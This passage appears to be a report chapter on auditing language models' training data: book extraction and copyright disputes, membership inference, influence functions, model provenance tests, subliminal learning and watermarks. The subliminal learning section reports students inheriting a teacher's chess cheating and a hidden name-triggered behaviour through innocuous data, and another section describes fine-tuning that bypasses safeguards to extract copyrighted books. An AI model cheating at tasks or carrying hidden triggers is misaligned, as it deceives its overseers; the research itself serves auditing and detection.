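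*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Most attempts on the study's thirteen books recovered at most 10% of the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books, including two under US copyright, *Harry Potter* and *1984*. The negative control was a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data had been collected, and none of the models produced even a loose continuation of its opening. They also failed on one older book, *The Duchess War*, which again shows that failing to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the training data.

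Under the strict standard, GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote a long continuation with the book's characters and plot, but no passage matched the book closely enough for long enough to count. The text might still matter in a copyright case, but it isn't evidence that the model had memorized the book's wording.

Extraction requires memorization, and a model can memorize only what it was trained on, so a long enough match also shows that the text was in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues apply this argument only to the passages they extracted and to the four nearly complete books. A few extracted pages don't show that the whole book was in the training data, since they could have come from a website that quoted them.

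### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not part of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. The researchers concluded that the books were already in the weights and that the safeguards had only hidden them.

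Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies above, accepts part of this. Cooper and others had already used fine-tuning to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT, so the technique can almost certainly reveal memorized text. Cooper mainly disputes how Liu and colleagues measured the 85–90%.

The researchers divided each book into excerpts of a few hundred words. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt at about half its original length, keeping events in the same order. The fine-tuned model then expanded each summary 100 separate times. The researchers marked every run of five or more words that appeared both in an output and anywhere in the book, excluding runs that were also in the prompt. Coverage is the share of the book's words that they marked.

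Cooper first objects that five words are far too few to show copying. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and the models generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so they had many chances to write it. If a phrase occurs six times in the book and once in the outputs, all six occurrences count as covered.

The second objection is that the summaries may give away the text the model is supposed to remember. For example, a novel might contain the sentence "Mira Tolland walked down to the river at dawn," and its summary might say "At dawn, Mira Tolland goes for a walk down by the river." A model that has never seen the novel could easily turn this into the original sentence, which would count as nine memorized words. Removing overlaps with the prompt would not help, because the sentence and the summary share at most two consecutive words.

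Cooper's third objection is that the study had no suitable negative control. The researchers could have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, to measure the coverage it reports when the models can't have memorized the text. They also fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real novels, but this tests the effect of the fine-tuning data and still evaluates the models on books they may have memorized. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before, while its longest exact match stayed at 18 words. Cooper notes that Liu and colleagues called this result near zero, although they treat similar percentages elsewhere as evidence of memorization.

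Their own detailed results show how little the coverage figure reveals by itself:

| Book | Model | Coverage | Longest match in one output | Matches of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go* | GPT-4o | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
| *Americanah* | GPT-4o | 38.5% | 212 words | 30 |
| *Normal People* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 18 words | 0 |
| *The Corrections* | GPT-4o | 26.3% | 20 words | 0 |

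GPT-4o's coverage of *Americanah* is almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.1's coverage of *Normal People*. But GPT-4o wrote 212 consecutive words of the novel, which is overwhelming evidence that it had memorized them, while DeepSeek-V3.1 never wrote more than 18 in a row, which doesn't meet the usual standard for extraction. By Cooper's count, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model have coverage of 20–51% with no match longer than 20 words.

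Cooper does not dispute the long matches. The longest in a single output exceeds 460 words, and neither chance nor a summary that leaked some of the text could produce a match that long. Liu and colleagues also report results for Llama 3.1 405B that fit their account of hidden memories. Before assistant training, the model produced matches of up to 2,680 words and reached 92% coverage. Training it to follow instructions reduced coverage to 10.5–24.5%, and fine-tuning raised it again to 49.7–80.3%. These percentages come from the disputed measure, but the pattern resembles unlearning, where suppressed knowledge often returns after retraining on something else.

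Liu and colleagues have not published a separate reply. The November 2026 version of their paper, released two months after Cooper's criticism, doesn't cite it but includes two relevant analyses. One estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared the outputs generated for one book with the text of an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11.1%. In the main experiments, the average was 35.2% after fine-tuning on the same author and 48.5% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Common phrases therefore can't account for most of the coverage. But the test doesn't answer Cooper's second objection, because the summaries described a different book from the one used for comparison and so could not leak its sentences.

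The other analysis checks whether models wrote longer matches when the summary overlapped more with the excerpt. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. This is further evidence that the long matches are genuine. It is less relevant to coverage, because the researchers correlated the overlap only with the longest match for each excerpt, while coverage also counts matches as short as five words. The summaries also may not have differed enough for an effect to show, because GPT-4o wrote them all from the same instructions.

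Liu and colleagues also found that all three models reproduced largely the same words from the same books, which they attribute to shared training data. That may be right, but the models also worked from the same summaries, so any leaked phrases would have been the same for each.

Coverage of 85–90% is well above every baseline in the study, so the models have very probably memorized a good deal of the text of the highest-scoring books. It is unclear how much, and coverage of 20–30% without long matches is weak evidence of any memorization. Running the procedure on recent books would resolve much of this uncertainty.

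The dispute matters for copyright. US judges ruled in 2025 that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their work. Liu and colleagues suggest that users could now extract such parts with little effort and read them instead of the originals. Cooper replies that the method produces scattered fragments mixed with other text, and that someone would need the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper also estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 per book. The long matches show that the models memorized parts of these books, but Cooper has the better argument on market substitution, because reading a few hundred words at a time would hardly replace a novel.

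### Searching the training data

All of these studies compare outputs with a book the researchers had already chosen. An auditor who has the training data can instead start from the output and search for its source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds long word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data and shows the documents that contain those matches.

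These tools use an index because reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, determines which half the phrase must be in, and repeats this with that half. A search of 4.5 trillion tokens takes only about 42 steps.

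If the index covers all the training data and doesn't contain the phrase, the model can't have copied it word for word. It may still have copied a version with different punctuation or spelling, so a careful auditor also runs a looser search. If the phrase is in the index, the auditor has to consider how unusual it is, because a common phrase will match thousands of documents, and the model may have learned it from all of them or put it together itself. Even when the phrase is long and distinctive, an auditor can't tell from the match alone which of several copies affected the output. Auditors can investigate this with influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training document on an output.

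For closed models, outsiders can search only public collections that may resemble the real training data. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, with 3.7 and 4.5 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest matches from each book. About 90% of these matches did not appear word for word in either collection. When the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation, however, they found most of them, and only about 13% of matches longer than 150 words were still missing. Of the 81 books, 80 are in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections. The researchers consider this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models learned from complete pirated copies.

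The evidence is suggestive, but these collections don't contain the whole web. A passage missing from both could come from another website, or from a copy that the developer bought and scanned. Liu and colleagues also found that more popular books were memorized more, with a rank correlation of 0.70, which they take as confirmation that exposure on the internet contributes to memorization.

Developers can search their own data, and Google apparently checks Gemini's outputs in a similar way. For some books, including *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty reply with a notice giving the book's title and the location of the match. An outside auditor can take such a notice as a sign that the developer has a copy of the text, but that copy may not have been in the training data.

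### Membership inference

Most training text leaves no passage that anyone can extract, since the weights have room for only a small part of it. Membership inference is an attempt to detect such text anyway, from how predictable the model finds it. The basic score is the average surprise per token over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A low score means the model predicted the text well. The auditor chooses a threshold and classifies every text that scores below it as training data.

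The main problem is that some texts are more predictable than others. A standard rental contract gets a low score even if the model has never seen it, and an experimental poem gets a high score even if it was in the training data. Auditors can correct for this by subtracting the score that a second model, not trained on the text, gives it. But the second model may differ in other ways, such as its knowledge of the subject, and it is hard to find a model that has certainly not seen a text that is widely available online.

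The signal is also weak, because a large model may process a given document only once among trillions of tokens, which changes its predictions for that document very little. And it is often unclear what counts as being in the training data. A news article may be absent although its quotations and most of its facts appear in other articles that are included. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several such methods on models with known training data and found that the methods did barely better than guessing in most settings.

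Some membership tests appear to work well because of how researchers chose the texts. Suppose they use articles from before the end of a model's training as members and later articles as non-members. The later articles mention new people and events, which is enough to make the model predict them less well. A test can then separate the two groups almost perfectly by detecting the date. As with probes, a useful check is to train a classifier on the texts alone, without access to the model. If the classifier separates the groups as well as the test does, the test's accuracy is not evidence that it detects membership.

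A valid test needs non-members that differ from the members only by chance. The developer can provide these by removing a random sample of documents before training. An author can also prepare a test without the developer's help. Before publishing a text, the author writes two equally good versions of ten sentences, tosses a coin to decide which version of each to publish, and keeps the others private. If the model was not trained on the text, it has no reason to prefer the published versions, and the chance that it gives all ten a higher probability than their alternatives is

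$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

or about 0.1%. The author can therefore state exactly how likely a false alarm is, which is impossible with an arbitrary threshold. The drawback is that this has to happen before publication, so it can't help with the books in current lawsuits. A model that saw each sentence only once may also show too little preference for the test to detect.

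Extracting a long passage of an existing text from a model is usually much better evidence that the text was in the training data than a membership score is. A membership score near chance doesn't show that the text was absent.

### Two rulings on copies in the weights

Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work matters legally even if no user ever extracts it. If they do, a company that distributes the model may be distributing copies of the work, and Cooper and colleagues note that courts could in principle order the model's destruction. The answer also affects which country's courts can hear a claim. Liu and colleagues explain that a British court can't hear a claim that is only about copying abroad, but might hear one about a model that is available in Britain and contains a copy. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether weights contained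 a copy, but they considered different models and different evidence.

In the first case, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. The court compared these outputs with the original lyrics, which had been in the training data, and ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. It concluded that the weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. Researchers make the same inference when they extract training text from a model and conclude that the model memorized it. The court also found that both the stored lyrics and the outputs could be infringing copies.

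In the other case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, so its remaining copyright claim depended largely on whether the model was an infringing copy. The High Court found that it was not, because Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". The court relied on evidence that the weights contained statistical patterns learned from the images. Liu and colleagues argue that the court might well have decided differently if the evidence had shown that the weights retained copies.

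The two courts disagree in part about the law, but they also ruled on very different facts. The Munich court had outputs that matched specific works, whereas the London court had a general account of what training does. Such an account isn't enough to determine whether a model has memorized a particular work, because Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* from the same training. Proof that a model stores nine songs is likewise only weak evidence about whether it stores a tenth.

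Neither ruling is necessarily final. Ahmed and colleagues described the Munich decision as under appeal in January 2026. *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability AI liable after all. The European Union's highest court is considering a related case about outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court, and liability for a response would not by itself decide whether the weights contain a copy.

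## Tracing paraphrases and derived models to their origin

A model can depend on a source without repeating its words. It may retell the plot of a novel, imitate the author's style, or rewrite a program in different code that does the same thing. The model itself may also be an altered copy of another model or have learned from another model's outputs. Counting matching words doesn't help in these cases, so the auditor has to work out what the model would have produced without the source.

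### Why overlap measures fail

Suppose a small-town mayor in a novel hides a flood warning so that market day can go ahead, and a model then writes a story about an official who conceals a storm forecast to save a fair. The two texts may not share even five consecutive words, so an overlap measure finds nothing, even if the model took the plot from the novel. A measure that compared themes would flag the story, but it would also match the novel to *Jaws*, in which a mayor keeps the beaches open despite a shark. Style is just as hard to trace, because a model can learn it from an author's imitators as well as from the author.

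Computer code is easier to study because researchers can run two programs and compare what they do. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models the first lines of functions from their training data and let them write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs, and a function counted as reproduced if at least 80% of the results agreed. For OLMo-3-32B, textual similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that this test flagged. In one of them, the model had reproduced specific values for particular cities in completely restructured code. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions that textual similarity flagged behaved differently from the original.

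Two programs can behave alike simply because the task has an obvious solution. As a control, Meeus and colleagues tested an earlier checkpoint of the same model, from before it trained on the code in question. This checkpoint already reproduced up to 6.3% of the functions, depending on the programming language. The researchers therefore counted only functions that the earlier checkpoint did not reproduce and that the later model reproduced with different text. These made up 1.0–3.4% of the functions tested. Some may still be false positives, because the later model had also trained on a lot of other code and may have become better at programming.

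The ideal control is a set of models that differ only in whether they trained on the source. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the usual definition, called counterfactual memorization:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[L(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'), x)\big]$$

$A(S)$ is a model trained on a random part $S$ of the data, and $L$ measures how well the model does on the text $x$. If models trained on the novel retell its plot in 30% of attempts and models trained without it do so in 28%, training on it accounts for only two percentage points. For plots and styles, $L$ would have to be something like the judgment of readers who don't know which model wrote which story.

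Training many large models for one audit is too expensive, but researchers who choose the training data can build in a cheaper control. *Hubble* (2025), which trained a family of models for studying memorization, inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training data and later checked which one the models assigned a higher probability. The models began to favor the inserted version after as few as four copies. This suggests that the coin-toss test for authors described earlier will often work only if each sentence appears in several places.

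### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if the developer removed one training example, or gave it a different weight, and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the output to explain, and $L$ is the loss, or prediction error. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes with each weight, and so how the example pulls on the weights during training. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the removal of that pull into a movement of the weights, and the gradient of the loss on $z'$ converts that movement into a change in the loss on $z'$. Dividing $\mathcal{I}$ by the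 number of training examples gives the estimated effect of removing $z$.

A model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the calculation. Suppose it predicts the same number every time, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, and trains on ten numbers whose average is 5. Training sets $\theta$ to 5. One of the ten numbers is 14, and the auditor wants to know how much it helped the model predict 8. The gradients are $5 - 14 = -9$ and $5 - 8 = -3$, and $H$ is 1, so

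$$\mathcal{I} = (-3)(1)(-9) = 27, \qquad \frac{27}{10} = 2.7$$

Actually removing the 14 moves $\theta$ to 4 and raises the loss from 4.5 to 8, an increase of 3.5. The estimate is too low because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and removing one of ten examples is a large one. With a hundred numbers and the same average, the estimate is 0.27 and the true increase is 0.28.

Large models need further approximations because $H$ is far too big to store or invert. For a model with a billion weights, it has $10^{18}$ entries. The crudest method leaves $H$ out and compares only the gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of $H$ by a product of two much smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses the gradients first and estimates $H$ from them. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier.

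### How the estimates compare with retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether these methods find the right training sentences. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For each question that only the full model got right, they examined the ten most influential training sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was 30%, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names, such as Paris and France.

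This low figure may be due as much to how models learn facts as to bad estimates. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and such sentences can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts tested. When the researchers retrained it without the sentences they found that mentioned both names, it lost only 261 of them. The filter may have missed some sentences, but an auditor can't assume that a model learned a fact only from the documents that state it.

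In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by fine-tuning a model on invented facts. One established method, TRAK, found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had fifty. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. The useful signal came from a few tokens in each document, and averaging over the whole document obscured it.

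Part of the problem was the standard loss. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the gradients of the standard loss and of an alternative, the negative log-odds, are related by

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

A token that the model has learned well, with $p = 0.99$, therefore counts for a hundredth as much under the standard loss as under the log-odds. Switching to the log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of relevant documents found by 35–72 percentage points, depending on the method. Yu and colleagues then used a separate set of real facts, removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% without them. For TRAK, switching to the log-odds alone increased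 the drop from 8% to 40%.

Computing the influence exactly gives the most accurate predictions. *MAGIC* (2025) does this by following the derivative back through every step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes its predictions as nearly perfect, but explaining one output takes about as much computation as the training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that the scores apply only to the run they came from, with its particular starting weights and data order, so the ranking of examples may differ in another run. That is acceptable for an auditor studying one particular model, but the auditor would need the training data, its order and the training code, which commercial developers don't share.

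*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates from methods that need less computation only weakly matched the effects of changing the data. Retraining is still the best check, but it takes a lot of computation even for research models. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of processor time. A list of influential documents is therefore a good place to start an investigation, but without retraining it is weak evidence that an output depended on any one of them.

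### Comparing the weights of two models

A company might take an open model, train it a little further and release it as its own work. An auditor who has the weights of both models can compare them position by position. Two independently trained models may also be similar in some respects if they share a design and have similar training data, so the auditor needs to know how much similarity to expect without copying.

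Random initialization lets an auditor test whether two models are independent. Developers set a model's starting weights at random, so the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and neuron 5 in one model has no special connection to neuron 5 in an independent one. The auditor can shuffle the neurons of one model 999 times and compare each version with the other model. If the original order matches better than every shuffled one, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two models were independent, is 1 in 1,000.

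A company that wanted to hide its model's origin could reorder the neurons, which changes the weights at each position but leaves the outputs the same. More robust tests therefore match up the neurons before comparing them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) checked one such test on two 7-billion-parameter models with the same design and training data but different starting weights and data order. The p-values were spread widely, as they should be for independent models, so similar training did not produce a false sign of copying.

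Other methods, often called fingerprints, give a similarity score instead of a p-value. Further changes to the copied model can make these scores misleading. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one parameter-based score showed almost no similarity after the copied model had been pruned (made smaller by removing some of its weights), and another stayed below 0.58. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares the models' attention patterns, and its scores for pruned copies never fell below 0.9879. A high score is useful only if independent models score clearly lower, and an auditor should test this on models of known origin.

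### The training-order test

Most suspect models are available only through their outputs. Comparing two models' answers is an unreliable test of origin, because independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles those derived from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such cases and proposes a test based on the order of the training data. Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and some of this difference remains after further training.

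Suppose Alice trained the original model and suspects that Bob's model is a copy. The test has five steps:

1. Alice shuffles her training data at random before training and keeps a record of the order.
2. She draws a random sample of passages from the data.
3. She measures the log-probability that Bob's model gives to each passage.
4. She subtracts the log-probability from a reference model that she knows to be independent, because some passages are easier to predict than others.
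5. She ranks the passages by the difference and calculates the correlation between these ranks and the training order.

If Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run, every order of the passages is equally likely, whatever the passages contain. Alice can therefore calculate exactly how often a correlation at least as high as hers would occur by chance.

Here is an invented example with five passages:

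| Position in training | Bob's model | Reference model | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70 | −68 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −50 | −49 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −82 | −82 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −61 | −64 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | −75 | −77 | 2 | 4 |

The rank correlation is calculated from the differences $d_i$ between position and rank:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

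Five passages have 120 possible orders. One gives a correlation of 1 and four give 0.9, so the p-value is $5/120 \approx 0.04$. Without the reference model, the correlation would have been −0.3, and Alice would have missed the connection.

Real correlations are much smaller, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.38 with 1,000 passages, which is not significant, and about $10^{-23}$ with a million.

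Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had made from Pythia and OLMo models with 1–12 billion parameters. They used passages totaling 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia descendants escaped detection, with p-values above $10^{-5}$, but further training had also badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also works when the interface returns only text, because Alice can estimate the probabilities from the model's predictions.

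The test also revealed a mistake in the documentation of one Pythia model. Its developers had listed it as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

Alice has a harder time showing that a text came from a copy of her model if she can't query the model that wrote it. One version of the test counts short phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, and checks whether later parts share more. On text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.002 with 6.4 million, so a few social media posts are too little text for this version. In another version, Alice repeats the end of her training with the data in a different order and checks whether her original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models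 do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, though p-values varied widely between samples. In experiments with tiny models, this version stopped working once Bob had trained his copy on about 1% as many documents as Alice had used.

A low p-value shows that Bob's model depends on Alice's training order, but not necessarily that he copied her weights. If the order were published, someone could train a new model on it from scratch. The Pythia developers trained models of different sizes on data in the same order, so a positive result can't show which size a suspect model came from. The test also requires a record of the training order. A developer who doesn't want to publish all of it could release the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

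Bob might instead have used distillation, training a separate "student" model on the outputs of Alice's "teacher" model. In a preliminary study, *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some comparison models with a teacher's written reasoning and others without it, then measured how well each predicted that reasoning. By comparing suspect models with both groups, they detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. They tested only one teacher and one kind of student, and an auditor would have to train new comparison models for each case.

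### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
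3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. They trained a student, which started as the same model without the instruction, on these examples.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). When both used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it named them in up to 97.9%.

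Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes to the weights affect the outputs on the training inputs. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ toward the teacher's outputs, using the squared error, its own change is

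$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the training inputs are about.

A model with two weights shows how this can transfer a preference. Suppose $w_2$ is the model's liking for wolves, and its output on number sequences is $w_1 + w_2$. The teacher's $w_2$ rises from 0 to 1, so its number output rises by 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 learns to match this output by raising each weight to 0.5, and now likes wolves more. If the student were a different model whose number output was $w_1 - w_2$, training it to raise that output by 1 would move $w_2$ to −0.5, and it would like wolves less.

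This agrees with the original experiments, in which the preference did not pass between different base models, for instance from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer in every combination they tested. They trained many students with different settings and compared them with control students, which had learned from number sequences without a preference:

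| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (Pythia, 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require the same starting weights, but it is far stronger between closely matched models. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of its number sequences, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

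Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in training. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

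Students can pick up skills and behaviours this way, as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A third student, trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

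An auditor who reads the training data in these experiments sees only numbers or ordinary answers. The information may not be in any single example. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their overall frequencies, and Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, while OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. Reading or filtering the data therefore can't rule out that a model has inherited something from another model. The auditor needs to know which model generated the data, and should compare the student with a control trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts. This comparison covers only the traits the auditor thinks to test.

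### Marks placed on purpose

Developers can make tracing easier by marking text before anyone trains on it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method in which the model makes a random selection of "green" tokens before writing each token, and then slightly favors them. The selection depends on the preceding text and a key, so someone with the key can recreate it and count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green at each step, and $g$ of $T$ tokens turn out to be green, the test score is

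$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If it contains 130, $z$ is about 4.2, and a score that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts.

A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this radioactivity, because the text contaminates the models that learn from it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which has a chapter on the same experiments, reports p-values below $10^{-5}$ even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Such a low p-value is good evidence that a model trained on watermarked text, but not that its developer collected the text deliberately, since users of the original model may have posted its answers online.

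Paraphrasing the text before training weakens the mark, because the new tokens are green only by chance. Suppose a paraphrase of the 200-token text leaves a quarter of the tokens and their contexts unchanged. The expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 107.5, and $z$ falls from 4.2 to about 1.1. The auditor would need 16 times as much text to restore the original $z$.

Authors can also mark human-written text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, then look for the same pairs in the suspect model's outputs. They detected the mark with p-values below 0.01 when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. This mark could survive some rewording, as long as both words in a pair remain. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb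 Your Data*, replace the text with paraphrases chosen using the probabilities that a separate scoring model assigns them. They could detect training on marked text that made up less than 0.001% of the training data, but their test requires the suspect model's token probabilities.

Further training on ordinary text can remove a watermark from a model's outputs. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained to produce watermarked text by themselves lost this ability after fine-tuning on normal text. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), such training makes the watermark harder to detect in a distilled model's outputs, but the watermark remains easy to identify in the weights. An auditor with access only to the outputs may therefore find no watermark in a model that learned from watermarked text. False accusations are also possible, because someone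 can train a model to imitate another developer's watermark and publish harmful text that appears to come from that developer.
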